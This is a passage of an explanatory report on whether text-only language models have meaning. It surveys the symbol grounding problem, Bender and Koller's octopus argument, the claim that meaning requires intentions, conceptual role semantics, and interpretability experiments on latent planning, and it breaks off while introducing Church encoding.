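# Whether text-only language models have meaning, and what adding senses changes

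## What it means to ask whether a text-only model has meaning

A large language model is a neural network that produces text. OpenAI's GPT-3 (2020), the first to become widely known, was trained only on text. Such a model can write sensibly about lemons, thunder and toothache without having been trained on any images, sounds or sensations. Linguists, philosophers and computer scientists disagree about whether the words it produces have meaning for the model. Some argue that the words have meaning only for the people who read them, because the model has no contact with the things the words stand for. Others argue that much of a word's meaning lies in its connections with other words and ideas, and that text carries many of those connections. They also disagree about whether adding a second modality (another kind of input, such as images or sound) creates meaning or enriches meaning that was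 already there.

### How a model learns from text

A neural network consists of layers of simple units joined by connections, and each connection carries a number, its weight. Training is the gradual adjustment of the weights. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, describe how this goes for language. Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words. At each position in the text the network then computes a probability for every possible next token, given the tokens so far:

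$$P(\text{token}_i \mid \text{token}_1, \ldots, \text{token}_{i-1})$$

After "To be or not to", a well-trained network gives "be" a high probability. During training, an algorithm compares the network's prediction with the actual next token and scores the error, usually as the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave that token. The error is about 0.7 for a probability of 0.5 and about 4.6 for a probability of 0.01. The algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this over a body of text that often runs to trillions of words. To write, the network picks a likely next token, adds it to the text and repeats the process with the longer text.

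Networks calculate with numbers, so they represent each token by an embedding, a list of often thousands of numbers. One can picture it as a point in a space with that many dimensions. Training sets these numbers too. "Dog" and "cat" appear in many of the same contexts, so similar numbers work for predicting what follows either word, and the two points end up close together. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, connect this with an idea from 1950s linguistics, that one can infer a word's meaning from the contexts in which it appears. Current networks also revise each embedding, layer by layer, using the surrounding passage. In Millière and Buckner's example, "The student chose the class because it was easy", the embedding of "it" comes to carry information from "class".

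After this process, a network can continue text plausibly but does not reliably answer questions. Developers therefore train it further on sample conversations and on responses that people have ranked. If all of that material is text, the model is still text-only, although people's judgements of what is accurate and helpful have helped shape it. Some arguments about reference depend on this later training.

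Training a system to predict words does not show that predicting words is all it does. Millière and Buckner call assuming otherwise the redescription fallacy, because it mistakes the objective that shaped a system for a complete description of what the system does. Natural selection favoured animals that left offspring, and some of those animals can also see and remember. This does not show that a language model has meanings, but a sceptic needs a better argument than the training objective. The better argument is that text contains words but not the things the words are about.

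### Sense, reference and grounding

"Meaning" covers at least two things, reference and sense, which the German logician Gottlob Frege distinguished in 1892. Reference is the relation between a word and the thing in the world it stands for. People once called a bright object in the sky at dawn the "morning star" and a bright object at dusk the "evening star". Both are the planet Venus, so the two names do not differ in reference. Yet people needed astronomy to discover that the morning star is the evening star, but not to know that the morning star is the morning star. Frege concluded that the names differ in sense, the way each presents its object.

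An expression can also have a sense without a referent. Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, give the example of "king of San Francisco", which refers to nobody, though people can still reason about where such a king would live. Schüle (2024), in *On the Semantics of Large Language Models*, applies Frege's and Bertrand Russell's theories to language models to narrow the vague question of whether they understand language to the meanings of words and sentences. The distinction between sense and reference suits text-only models because a large body of text contains many descriptions of Venus, comparisons with other planets and inferences about its surface, but not the planet itself.

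Text-only models may lack what is usually called grounding, a connection between symbols and the world. The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad set out the "symbol grounding problem" in 1990 by imagining someone who knows no language trying to learn Chinese from only a Chinese-Chinese dictionary. Each entry leads only to more characters, never to the things they stand for. Harnad had in mind the AI programs of the time, which followed explicit rules for handling symbols. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that networks that compute with embeddings face the same difficulty in a new form. They also found that researchers use "grounding" in five senses, and much confusion comes from switching between them.

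| Kind of grounding | What it connects | For the word "dog" |
|---|---|---|
| Referential | a representation and something in the world | the word and actual dogs |
| Sensorimotor | a representation and traces of perception or movement in the same system | the word and a stored image of a dog |
| Relational | a word and other words | "dog" and "pet" or "furry" |
| Communicative | the interpretations of people in conversation | two speakers checking that they have the same animal in mind |
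| Epistemic | a word and a store of information | the word and a database entry on dogs |

Training on text supplies relational grounding directly. The dispute is over whether a text-only model can also have referential grounding and, if it cannot, whether relations among words are enough for meaning. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that adding a camera would not by itself provide referential grounding, because a stored image is one more representation, and something still has to tie it to the world. They count referential grounding as the kind that matters for their problem, and hold that a model could have it without sense organs. *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) offers one account of how this could happen: people use words to pick things out, this practice leaves traces in the relations among words, and training turns the traces into stable numerical relations inside the model.

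### Four questions that are easy to confuse

Someone who asks whether a language model "has meaning" may be asking any of the following.

1. Do the model's internal states mean anything at all, apart from what readers make of its output? A printed novel means a great deal, but only to people who can read it. A model might be in the same position as the book.
2. Do its states mean what ours do? A model may link lemons with sourness, yellow and lemonade much as a person does, or its concept may differ in ways that conversation seldom exposes.
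3. Do its words refer to things? If a model writes something false about Paris, the sentence may be a mistake about a city in France, or it may be about nothing.
4. Does the model have experiences? There may or may not be anything that it feels like to be one.

This report considers three questions: whether a text-only model's states have meaning, how closely that meaning resembles human meaning, and whether the model's words refer to anything. Answering one need not settle the others. The phrase "the king of San Francisco" means something but refers to nobody. Conversely, philosophers who follow Saul Kripke hold that a speaker can refer to a person by name while knowing almost nothing about them. Experiments can measure how closely a model's states resemble human concepts. Whether those states mean anything at all depends far more on which theory of meaning one accepts, so a high similarity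 score alone will not convince a sceptic.

Deciding whether a text-only model has meaning does not settle whether it has experiences. Havlík (2023), in *Meaning and understanding in large language models*, reports the computer scientist Anders Søgaard's argument that understanding language does not require consciousness, since people's understanding of it can be unconscious. Krzanowski (2025), in *Consciousness, normativity, and intrinsic meaning in large language models*, argues that even a conscious model's words could lack any meaning of their own. If both are right, neither meaning nor consciousness guarantees the other. The debate about machine consciousness also uses different evidence. Millière and Buckner describe an emerging consensus among philosophers and cognitive scientists that current language models are unlikely to be conscious, and the reasons they list, such as the absence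 of a living body or of certain feedback loops, have little to do with what words mean.

"Understanding" is harder to classify because people use it for different combinations of the four. Coelho Mollo and Millière decline to claim that models understand anything, though they argue that a model's states can be about the world.

### Why the question outlives text-only products

Most leading models are now multimodal, meaning that developers train them on text and at least one other modality, usually images. According to Anthropic's *Models overview*, every current Claude model accepts images as well as text. The term "LLM" has broadened accordingly, and the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) uses it for systems that process images and computer code as well as systems confined to language. Older papers on "LLMs" are generally about text-only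 models, so their conclusions do not automatically apply to multimodal ones.

Text-only models remain useful for testing what can be learned from language alone. Children learn to talk while surrounded by things they can touch and people they can watch, so it is very hard to tell how much of a person's concept came from words. A text-only model learns only from text, so if its concept of a lemon resembles a person's, the resemblance came from text and whatever the network's design contributes. Comparing it with a multimodal model that is otherwise alike can then show what images add. A model trained on text and photographs has still never tasted a lemon, so one can ask what it learned about sourness from text, just as one can ask what a text-only model learned about yellow.

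### What researchers have believed

For *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?*, Michael, Holtzman and colleagues (2022) surveyed researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of computer science that deals with human language. They ran the survey in May and June 2022, some months before the release of ChatGPT, and reported answers from 327 active researchers, about 5% of those who met their publication requirement. Of those who took a side, 51% agreed that some generative model trained only on text, with enough data and computing power, "could understand natural language in some non-trivial sense". When the model also had access to images, sensor readings or similar data, 67% agreed.

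The gap between those figures implies that at least roughly one respondent in six thought a model with no understanding from text alone could gain some from other kinds of data. About a third thought that even a multimodal model could not understand. The survey is an imperfect measure of opinion on meaning, though. Michael and colleagues deliberately left "understand" undefined and told respondents to use the word as they thought the field should. Answers also differed by region, with 61% of respondents in the United States agreeing that a text-only model could understand, against 31% in Europe. Americans made up 58% of the sample but only about 35% of the membership of the field's main professional association, so a more representative sample might not have split evenly.

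A newer survey suggests less scepticism, but the evidence is weak. Between November 2024 and January 2025, Højer, Jakobsen and colleagues (2025), in *Research Community Perspectives on "Intelligence" and Large Language Models*, collected complete responses from 303 researchers in NLP, machine learning, neuroscience and related fields. Asked which of a list of abilities current systems such as ChatGPT lacked, 36% ticked understanding and 63% ticked consciousness, so many of them clearly distinguished the two. Højer and colleagues read the 36% as a change since 2022. But the earlier question was about what a text-only model could in principle do, while the later one was about existing products, some of which by then took images. Not ticking an ability is also weak evidence that a respondent believed the systems had it, since 47% did not tick embodiment even though ChatGPT has no body.

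Answers also differ by discipline, at least on the related question of whether language models know things. *Defining Knowledge* (2024) found that 54% of the philosophers surveyed denied this and 11% affirmed it, while 31% of the computer scientists denied it and 34% affirmed it. Both groups were more willing to accept that such models could know things in theory.

Models have improved a great deal since these researchers answered, but published views still differ widely. *The Outputs of LLMs Are Meaningless* argues that meaningful speech requires intentions of a kind that language models cannot plausibly have. *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (2026) argues that it is hard to maintain that frontier models do not understand language at all after having long, coherent conversations with them.

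Such verdicts rest on different theories of meaning. Emily Bender and Alexander Koller use a thought experiment about an octopus eavesdropping on a telegraph cable to argue that a learner with access only to the forms of words cannot learn what they mean. Piantadosi and Hill reply that meaning comes largely from conceptual role, the part a concept plays in a system of thought. They also make what amounts to an enrichment claim, that a new sense adds to meaning a system already has rather than creating meaning where there was none. Others, drawing on Kripke and Hilary Putnam, look to factors outside the model. Human speakers linked the word "Paris" to the city long ago, and on this view a model that learns the word may inherit that link.

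## The case that text alone cannot give meaning

The strongest case against meaning in text-only models rests on what text leaves out. If meaning requires something that no text contains, training a larger network on more text will not supply it. This argument does not depend on the models' mistakes, which have become rarer as the models have improved. Critics say a text-only model lacks three things: contact with what its words are about, perceptual content such as the look or taste of a lemon, and an intention to communicate. These complaints are separate, though writers often combine them. A security camera takes in images of a street without intending to tell anyone about it, so giving a model a camera might answer one complaint but not another.

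### Harnad's dictionary

Harnad (1990), in *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, argued against the theory that human thinking is the manipulation of symbols by explicit rules that depend only on the symbols' shapes. People can interpret the symbols in such a system as standing for things, as they do with the words in a book. Harnad objected that this makes the system's meanings "parasitic on the meanings in our heads". Our own thoughts have meaning without an outside reader, so thinking cannot consist only of manipulating symbols.

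Harnad's dictionary example has two versions. In the easier one, the learner already speaks another language. The task is still very hard, but cryptologists have managed something similar with ancient languages by drawing on a first language, experience of the world and guesses about what people were likely to have written. In the harder version, the learner has no first language. Harnad thought this task impossible, and he added in a note that access to all of Chinese literature would not help. The note applies directly to language models, which begin training with no first language and then process a comparable body of text.

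Harnad proposed tying some words to the senses and defining the rest in terms of those words. A person who has seen many horses develops internal detectors for the features that distinguish horses from, say, donkeys, and "horse" becomes the name for whatever sets those detectors off. "Stripes" works the same way. A dictionary can then explain that a zebra is a horse with stripes, and someone who has never seen a zebra could recognise one. So Harnad did not think every word needs its own sensory experience, and *How Is Meaning Grounded in Dictionary Definitions?* (2008) examines how many do. His objection to a text-only learner is that it has no words tied to the senses to start from.

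It is less clear whether the argument covers neural networks. Harnad did not count them as symbol systems, and he suggested that they could connect names to sensory patterns. Coelho Mollo and Millière point out that his target was narrower than that of the philosopher John Searle. In Searle's "Chinese room" of 1980, a person who knows no Chinese answers Chinese questions by following rules, and Searle meant the example to count against neural networks too. But the networks Harnad thought could connect names to sensory patterns received sensory input. A text-only model receives numbers that stand for tokens, and those numbers are as arbitrary as the characters in the dictionary. It falls outside Harnad's definition of a symbol system, but it still lacks the connection to sensory input that he thought symbols needed.

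Good performance would not refute Harnad. He wrote that grounding is a problem for models of the mind, and that an AI system that does its job does not need meanings of its own. But he suspected that grounding would improve performance, especially in robotics and machine vision.

### The octopus on the cable

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, turned this worry into an argument about language models. ("NLU" is natural language understanding.) They begin by separating form from meaning. Form is anything observable about language, such as marks on a page or sounds. Meaning is a relation between expressions and communicative intents, the purposes for which people use them:

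$$M \subseteq E \times I$$

Here $E$ is the set of expressions, $I$ is the set of communicative intents, and $M$ contains every pair $(e, i)$ in which someone can use expression $e$ to convey intent $i$. For example, $M$ pairs "Open the window!" with the aim of getting someone to open a window. Understanding an expression means getting from $e$ to $i$.

An expression also has a standing meaning $s$, which stays the same across its uses. A second relation, $C \subseteq E \times S$, links expressions to their standing meanings. Listeners usually work out $s$ from the words, then use what they know about the speaker and the situation to infer $i$. For example, if a photographer asks someone to "do a Napoleon", the person has to infer that this means putting a hand inside a coat.

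The argument follows from these definitions. Both relations connect expressions to something outside language, but text contains only the expressions, without the intents or standing meanings. A learner that sees only expressions therefore has no way to find out what they are paired with, however many examples it sees.

Bender and Koller illustrate this with a story. Two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and exchange telegraph messages through an underwater cable. A highly intelligent octopus, O, taps the cable. It knows no English and cannot see the islands, but it is very good at finding statistical patterns and in time learns to predict B's replies accurately. One day it cuts the cable and answers A in B's place.

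At first O does well, because most of the messages are small talk and a reply only has to sound right. Then A invents a coconut catapult, sends instructions for building one and asks how B's turned out. O does not know what "coconut" or "rope" refers to, so it cannot build anything. It can still send praise like B's, and A may accept this, but only because A supplies the meaning. Finally a bear attacks A, who has some sticks and begs for help making a weapon. To help, O would have to connect words to objects and reason about what those objects can do. Bender and Koller say that O fails at this.

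The story combines a prediction about behaviour with a claim about meaning, and the prediction now looks wrong. Bender and Koller gave the bear problem to GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, and one of its suggestions was to punch the bear and run to the store. They also found that GPT-2 could not complete "Three plus five equals", and argued that no pure language model could solve such problems. Two years later, Piantadosi and Hill cited language models that solved complex quantitative problems. Bender and Koller had also argued that the amount of text makes no difference, because people always have new things to say and O would have to memorise infinitely many replies. But a network that finds general patterns does not need to memorise each reply.

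These results do not refute the claim about meaning. O could give excellent advice about coconuts and still be unable to pick one out from a row of objects. Bender and Koller make the same point with two other examples. In one, a model trained on all the well-formed Java code published on GitHub has to run a program. In the other, a model trained on English text and a separate set of unlabelled photographs has to say how many dogs in a picture are jumping. Bender and Koller agree that these tests are unfair, but they say that is the point, because someone who knows what the language means could pass them.

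Bender and Koller partly accept one objection to their Java example. Code on GitHub includes unit tests, short pieces of code that state what output a program should give for a certain input. A learner could use these to work out some of what Java means. Bender and Koller reply that such a learner would need to be able to recognise and interpret the tests, and would then have partial grounding as well as form. They make a similar exception for systems trained on examples in which people have marked, say, that one sentence follows from another. Their argument is therefore about models trained only to predict text, and arguably doesn't cover chatbots that developers have trained further on people's judgements of their answers.

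Bender and Koller consider systems that learn to translate without ever seeing matched texts in two languages. They write that if these systems became as accurate as ordinary translation systems, this would seem to contradict their conclusion that text alone cannot give meaning. They then suggest that accurate translation might not require understanding. Because they can give this reply, success on a text task cannot show whether a model has learned meaning, and their argument has to depend on how they define meaning.

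Proponents of this view also appeal to how children learn. Dutch children who watched German television did not learn German, and toddlers did not learn words from a speaker behind a screen but did learn them from someone attending to the same object. These findings are good evidence that children need other people to learn language, but weaker evidence about what a very different learner could get from vastly more text.

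### What a person knows about a knife

The psychologists Lake and Murphy (2020), in *Word meaning in minds and machines*, ask whether language models represent words as people do. They accept that the models of the time were fairly good at judging which words are similar. But people do much more than that with words, and Lake and Murphy list five things that word meanings must allow someone to do:

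- describe what they perceive, or understand such a description;
- choose words to suit their desires, goals and plans;
- respond properly to instructions;
- make and understand new combinations, such as "apartment dog";
- change their beliefs because of what someone tells them.

The argument's main example is the word "knife". A text-only model's embedding for "knife" lies close to those for "blade" and "sharp", but these are words too, and the model represents them by their relations to further words. Nothing in the embedding would let it recognise a knife on a table. People connect words to concepts, and they connect those concepts to the world through perception and movement. When someone shouts "Watch out for the car!", the listener's concept of a car includes what cars look like and where they drive, so they know what to look for and which way to jump.

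Acting on instructions raises a similar difficulty. To obey "Pick up the knife", a robot needs to know which object to reach for and how to hold it. When Lake and Murphy gave GPT-2 this instruction, it continued with advice to put the knife in a pocket if the blade was still on.

They do not think that adding a camera solves the problem. They tested two systems. One, trained on photographs with captions, described a car with its bonnet open as having a suitcase on top. The other, trained to sort photographs into labelled categories, recognised ordinary umbrellas, but for pictures of animals sheltering under leaves and flowers, it typically ranked "umbrella" about 181st out of 1,000 labels. An umbrella's purpose is to keep off the rain, and pictures do not show purposes directly. These results are about the systems of 2020, but the broader argument is that links between words and images do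 not amount to a concept unless they are connected to knowledge of parts, causes and uses.

That argument also gives the other side some support. Much of what people know about parts and uses is available in writing, and Lake and Murphy allow that a large body of text might contain the facts about dull blades and broken handles. They also describe flight-booking programs whose words connect to real tickets and flights, although the programs contain no information about what an aeroplane looks like. Words can therefore be connected to things without perceptual content. Lake and Murphy's evidence supports the conclusion that a text-only model's concept of a knife differs from ours, but not that the model has no such concept.

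### The argument from missing intentions

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, defend the most sweeping conclusion. They rely on what a speaker must contribute to give words a meaning:

1. Words have a literal meaning on a particular occasion only if whoever produces them has suitable intentions and beliefs about what the words mean.
2. Language models cannot plausibly have these intentions.
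3. So the outputs of language models have no literal meaning.

The main support for the first premise comes from ambiguous words. Suppose Sita sees something stuck in a window, takes it for a small flying animal and says "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see that it is a piece of sports equipment and thinks she means that. Hattiangadi and Schoubye expect most people to judge that what she said is false. If so, her intention helped to fix what "bat" meant, even though her listeners' interpretation was more natural. Hattiangadi and Schoubye extend the point to pronouns, to words like "tall", and then to all words. They reason that any string of sounds could mean countless different things in different possible languages, so something about the speaker has to settle which language is in use.

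The intentions need not be deliberate. Hattiangadi and Schoubye describe an implicit intention as a connection from an internal representation to behaviour. Sita has such an intention if her concept of the animal leads her to say "bat".

They base the second premise on how models work. Tokens often do not match units of meaning, and the token for "bat" gets the same vector whichever kind of bat the text is about. Training adjusts the network to predict tokens, so any beliefs it has would be about which tokens tend to occur together. The same kind of network can also process protein sequences or brain scans, and nothing in the vectors indicates which kind of data they represent.

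The claim about "bat" holds only for the vector that enters the network, before the layers revise it to fit the context. Hattiangadi and Schoubye cite Lake and Murphy on this point, but Lake and Murphy explain that in "She swims toward the bank" the later representation of "bank" should fit a river. The comparison with proteins and brain scans is harder to dismiss, though a similar worry applies to brains, whose cells exchange electrical pulses that aren't labeled with what they are about.

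Anyone who holds that chatbot answers are meaningless must explain why they seem meaningful and how people can learn from them. Hattiangadi and Schoubye use an example from Putnam, in which an ant crawling across sand happens to leave a trail that looks like an English sentence. The ant has said nothing, but a passer-by will read the trail as if a competent speaker had written it. They call the meaning the passer-by supplies "ersatz meaning". Similarly, when a chatbot answers a question about flying mammals by mentioning bats, readers assume it means the animal, because only then is the answer relevant and likely to teach them something. They can form true beliefs this way, although on this view nobody has told them anything.

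This explains how readers choose an interpretation, but not why the sentences so often turn out true on that interpretation, when marks left by an ant would not. An obvious explanation is that models learn from text whose writers meant what they wrote. Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald compare a model to a photocopier, which has no intentions but still produces meaningful copies. Hattiangadi and Schoubye answer that a copier preserves the meaning of its original, whereas a model preserves only statistical patterns. They imagine a community whose language has the grammar of English but very different meanings. If its texts had the same statistical patterns as ours, a model trained on them would learn the same weights and produce the same outputs as a model trained on ours. The example assumes that meanings could change completely while every relation among the words stayed the same. Anyone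 who thinks meaning lies largely in those relations will reject that assumption.

Another reply is that a model can inherit reference from the community whose words it learned. Hattiangadi and Schoubye, following Kripke, hold that even borrowing a name requires an intention to use it as others do. So the main question is whether models have anything like that intention.

### What planning experiments show about intentions

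In 2022, Piantadosi and Hill distinguished two senses of "intention". A speaker has semantic intent when their words come from an internal representation of what they mean, and pragmatic intent when they plan what to say for the effect it might have. Piantadosi and Hill argued that language models have semantic intent because the networks turn internal states into words. They thought models probably also plan implicitly, but had little direct evidence.

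Researchers have since looked inside models for planning. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) say a model plans a word only if an internal representation of that word causes the model both to produce it later and to choose earlier words that suit it. Being able to read a future word from the network's activity is not enough, since the network might not use that information.

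Hanna and Ameisen tested this on the Qwen-3 models, which work with text alone, using prompts such as "Someone who handles financial records is". The next word should be "an" if the model is going to write "accountant". The smallest models always chose "a". The largest model they examined internally, which has 14 billion parameters (adjustable numbers such as weights), chose "an" in more than 80% of the cases that called for it. They broke the network's activity down into features, patterns that each tend to respond to one concept, and found that features for "accountant" were already active before the model wrote the article. Switching off such features made the model less likely to write "an" in cases it had gotten right, and amplifying them corrected many errors.

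Models plan less consistently over longer stretches. Hanna and Ameisen describe work by Jack Lindsey and colleagues (2025) in which Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku completed a rhyming couplet about a carrot. A representation of "rabbit" was active before the model began the second line, and changing it altered both the final word and the words leading up to it. The Qwen-3 models often rhymed but showed little planning of this kind.

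Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, compared three families of models on the same task. In the largest model of each family, they could read information about the coming rhyme from the network's state at the line break. They then replaced that state with one from a couplet with a different rhyme. In Google's Gemma-3-27B, which also accepts images, this switched the rhyme in up to 63% of attempts, across five pairs of prompts. It had almost no effect in Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, because those models kept using the last word of the first line. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) reports that planning also depends on the task. Models trained on sentences from an artificial grammar planned mainly for the next few tokens, while models trained to find paths planned further ahead.

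These experiments partly support Piantadosi and Hill. Some models prepare words in advance, and this affects the text leading up to those words. But the goal in each case is a word or a route. None of the experiments tests whether a model chooses a sentence for its effect on a reader, so there is little evidence for pragmatic intent in Piantadosi and Hill's sense.

The results bear more strongly on semantic intent. An "accountant" feature that leads a model to write "an accountant" looks very much like what Hattiangadi and Schoubye call an implicit intention, a connection from an internal representation to behaviour. They could reply that the feature represents only a string of letters, but one of Hanna and Ameisen's findings counts against that. When a model was preparing a Spanish noun, the active features responded to the English word for the same thing, so they were not tied to the Spanish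 spelling. The Spanish experiments were less successful overall, however.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye also reply that a pattern of relations never determines what its parts are about. The pattern that defines "and" in logic also describes an electrical circuit that switches on only when both inputs are on. If they are right, an "accountant" feature could have all the right connections and still not be about accountants. But this changes the objection from a claim that models lack intentions to a claim that their internal states lack content, which is what the complaints about contact and perception were meant to show.

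### The premise behind the other two complaints

Chalmers (2023), in *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?*, reconstructs one version of the critics' argument, that language models lack genuine thought because they lack senses and genuine thought requires them. He identifies the claim that thought requires senses as the key premise. Harnad holds something close to it for word meaning, as do Lake and Murphy. Bender and Koller require only that meaning connect language to something outside it. They allow communicative intents to be about bank accounts, computer files and imaginary worlds, none of which anyone has to see or touch.

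Piantadosi and Hill object that Bender and Koller assume, without showing, that reference is the key to meaning. The complaints about contact and perception both depend on a similar premise, that relations among words cannot give those words any meaning unless some of the words also connect to something other than words. On this premise, it doesn't matter how many of these relations a system learns or how well it uses them.

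## The case that meaning lies in relations between concepts

Philosophers had rejected this premise decades before large language models existed. According to conceptual role semantics, a concept gets its meaning from the part it plays in someone's thinking: what prompts them to apply it, what they infer from it and how it affects what they do. The idea descends from Ludwig Wittgenstein's suggestion that the meaning of a word is its use. The best-known defenders of conceptual role semantics wrote about people, so applying it to text-only models takes several further steps, which Piantadosi and Hill set out in 2022.

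### What a conceptual role is

In a simplified example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Conceptual Role Semantics*, to have the concept of a vixen is to be ready to infer "x is a vixen" from "x is a female fox", and "x is a mammal" from "x is a vixen". The second inference doesn't work in reverse, since most mammals are not vixens. A conceptual role is therefore more specific than an association between two words.

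Gilbert Harman, in *(Nonsolipsistic) Conceptual Role Semantics* (1987), bases the theory on four claims. Words get their meanings from the concepts and thoughts that people use them to express. Thoughts get their contents from the concepts that make them up. Concepts get their contents from their functional role in perception, reasoning and the decisions that lead to action. This role also includes relations to past, present and future things in the world.

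Harman takes calculation to be the basic use of symbols. Someone adding a column of figures, for example, uses numerals without communicating with anyone. Bender and Koller, by contrast, define meaning through the purposes for which people communicate. If Harman is right, a symbol can have content before anyone uses it to communicate, so a model could lack communicative intentions and still have states that mean something.

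In *Advertisement for a Semantics for Psychology* (1986), Ned Block says that a word's conceptual role includes only the causes and effects that matter for inference, decisions and the like, just as the culinary role of herring includes only what bears on human dining. Suppose that a thinker has an inner sentence "Felix is a cat → Felix is an animal". The arrow means "if … then" if adding "Felix is a cat" tends to produce "Felix is an animal", and adding "Felix is not an animal" tends to produce "Felix is not a cat". In Block's later encyclopedia entry, *Semantics, Conceptual Role* (1997), a role also includes the effects a thought would have had in other circumstances. A list of everything a system has ever written would therefore not be enough to establish its concepts.

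Physics shows why someone might prefer roles to definitions. Block recalls meeting "energy", "momentum", "acceleration" and "mass" all at once in a first physics course, and never learning to define them in familiar words. What he learned was how to use the terms together to get the right numbers. Piantadosi and Hill make the same point with Newton's law:

$$f = m \cdot a$$

Newton's second law relates force, mass and acceleration without defining any of them. If a 2-kilogram trolley accelerates at 3 metres per second squared, the force on it is 6 newtons. The same force would accelerate a 4-kilogram trolley at 1.5 metres per second squared. A student who can make such inferences has a good part of each concept, even if they have no idea what mass ultimately is.

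A single equation is not enough to fix what its terms mean. Ohm's law, which makes voltage the product of current and resistance, has the same form as Newton's second law, which makes force the product of mass and acceleration. Someone who knew only that one quantity was the product of two others could not tell mechanics from electricity. They would also need to know that acceleration is a change in velocity, that heavy things are hard to push, and so on. Defenders of conceptual roles are betting that enough such relations will rule out the wrong interpretations.

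### Roles inside the head and long-armed roles

Defenders disagree about whether a concept's role extends outside the body. Harman thinks it does, because part of what makes a concept the concept of red is its involvement in seeing red things. Block calls such roles "long-armed" and prefers "short-armed" ones, which stop at the skin. He adds a separate account of reference, because two people could have identical inner roles and still refer to different things if their surroundings differed. He also suspects that the disagreement is largely verbal, since a long-armed role consists of a short-armed role and an outer part that looks very much like a theory of reference.

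This division lets Block answer an objection from the philosopher Jerry Fodor. Fodor said that explaining meaning by the manipulation of symbols was like saying that "Napoleon won at Waterloo" means a set of instructions for finding that sentence in a library. The search would lead only to more words, not to Napoleon. Harnad's dictionary raises much the same worry. Block replies that a role is something more than the words that have it, and that the theory of reference should explain how "Napoleon" connects to the man.

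Neither version includes the claim that relations among words are enough for every concept. Even Block's short-armed roles run from sensory inputs to bodily movements, so a person's role for "red" includes signals from the eyes. A text-only model takes in and produces only tokens. Block was also willing to accept that his theory might describe only human meaning.

The theory suggests which concepts a text-only model should learn most easily. Harman thinks logical words such as "and" probably get their content entirely from reasoning. "Because" depends mostly on its role in explanation, and perception may not matter at all. Shape and number concepts depend partly on perception, since people look at triangles and count things they can see. Colour concepts depend on perception most, but part of their content is still inferential. For example, a green fruit may be unripe, and nothing is both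 red and green in the same place at the same time. A model could learn these facts from text and still lack much of what "red" means to a sighted person.

If a model can have part of a role, we need a way to compare partial roles. Block faced the same problem with people. If every inference counts towards meaning, two people have different concepts of a tiger when only one of them infers danger from "tiger". By that standard, hardly any two people would share a concept. One solution is to count only certain inferences, but philosophers have not agreed on which. Block guesses that a scientific theory should replace the choice between "same meaning" and "different meaning" with degrees of similarity along many dimensions. We could then ask how far a model's concept of a tiger resembles ours, and in what respects.

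### The postage stamp

Piantadosi and Hill begin their argument with words that mean something but have no obvious referent, such as "justice" and "wit". People can also think about things that don't exist, such as an accordion the size of an aphid, and things that could not exist, such as a perpetual motion machine. Even when a word seems to stand for an object, its meaning may not depend on that object. People might point to a sheet of paper and call it a treaty, but the treaty remains valid if someone burns the paper.

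These examples vary in strength. Someone who thinks meaning depends on reference can say that "aphid-sized accordion" gets its meaning from "aphid" and "accordion", both of which refer. Harnad explained "zebra" the same way, as a horse with stripes. Bender and Koller can accept the examples too, because their account allows communicative intents to be about imaginary worlds. "Justice" is harder to explain by breaking it into parts that refer.

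The main example is "postage stamp", a term that does have ordinary physical referents. Piantadosi and Hill argue that none of a stamp's physical features is essential. A country could make its stamps from clear glass. Stamps could be too small to see, or larger than a house for posting very large packages. Intelligent ants might use pheromones as stamps. Nobody considered all these possibilities when learning the word, yet people can recognise them as stamps. Piantadosi and Hill conclude that reference cannot determine the concept.

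Piantadosi and Hill instead describe a stamp as, very roughly, something you pay for and attach to a letter so that someone will deliver it. The concept depends on "payment", "letter" and "delivery", and when one of those changes, "stamp" changes with it. Once credit cards existed, people knew without being told that they could buy stamps with them. Piantadosi and Hill add that someone who has the right relations between concepts can use them to work out what the word refers to.

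Piantadosi and Hill apply this view to language models. They argue that a model that assigns high probability to people sticking stamps on letters to have them delivered has acquired some important parts of the concept of a stamp, though they do not claim that it has the whole concept. Reference, for them, is one optional part of a concept's role, relevant to some concepts and not to others, much as colour is. They expect new senses to enrich a model's concepts, just as discovering that water is H₂O enriched a concept that people already had.

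The stamp example is good evidence that appearance does not define a stamp. It is weaker evidence that the concept needs no contact with the world, because the explanation relies on "payment", "letter" and "delivery", and a critic can ask where those words get their meaning. Stamps are also an unusually favourable example because people make them for a purpose, which is a natural way to define them. Lemons don't have a purpose in the same sense, and someone who knew every use of a lemon but nothing about its taste or smell would seem to be missing more.

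### What a model's design can and cannot settle

If meaning lies in relations among internal states, finding out what a model means requires examining those states. Piantadosi and Hill therefore reject arguments based on a model's architecture (the way its units are arranged), training data or training objective. Two networks with the same architecture can develop very different internal relations, and a network may learn things that its objective does not specify.

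Piantadosi and Hill give the example of AlphaFold, a network that predicts the shapes of proteins. Its developers trained it on single proteins and never showed it a zinc ion. Yet it often arranges a protein correctly around the place where a zinc ion belongs, presumably because zinc had shaped some of the proteins in its training data. Piantadosi and Hill think that human concepts leave similar traces in text by affecting what people write. A network may be able to infer the relations among the concepts from these traces, much as a physicist can infer a theory of gravity from the moon's movements.

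A model's architecture and training data limit what it can learn. A network cannot recover information that its data do not contain, and a very small network cannot represent a very large system of concepts. Piantadosi and Hill therefore go too far when they say that nothing about a model's meanings follows from its architecture or data. Finding out what a model has learned within those limits still requires examining its internal states.

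### How a symbol gets a meaning from other symbols

Church encoding, a technique that the logician Alonzo Church invented, provides a miniature example of meaning from relations. It uses the lambda calculus, a formal language that contains nothing except functions. The expression $\lambda x.\,x$ stands for the function that takes an input $x$ and returns it unchanged. To apply a function, one writes its input to its right. The language has no symbols for truth or logic, so one has to build them:

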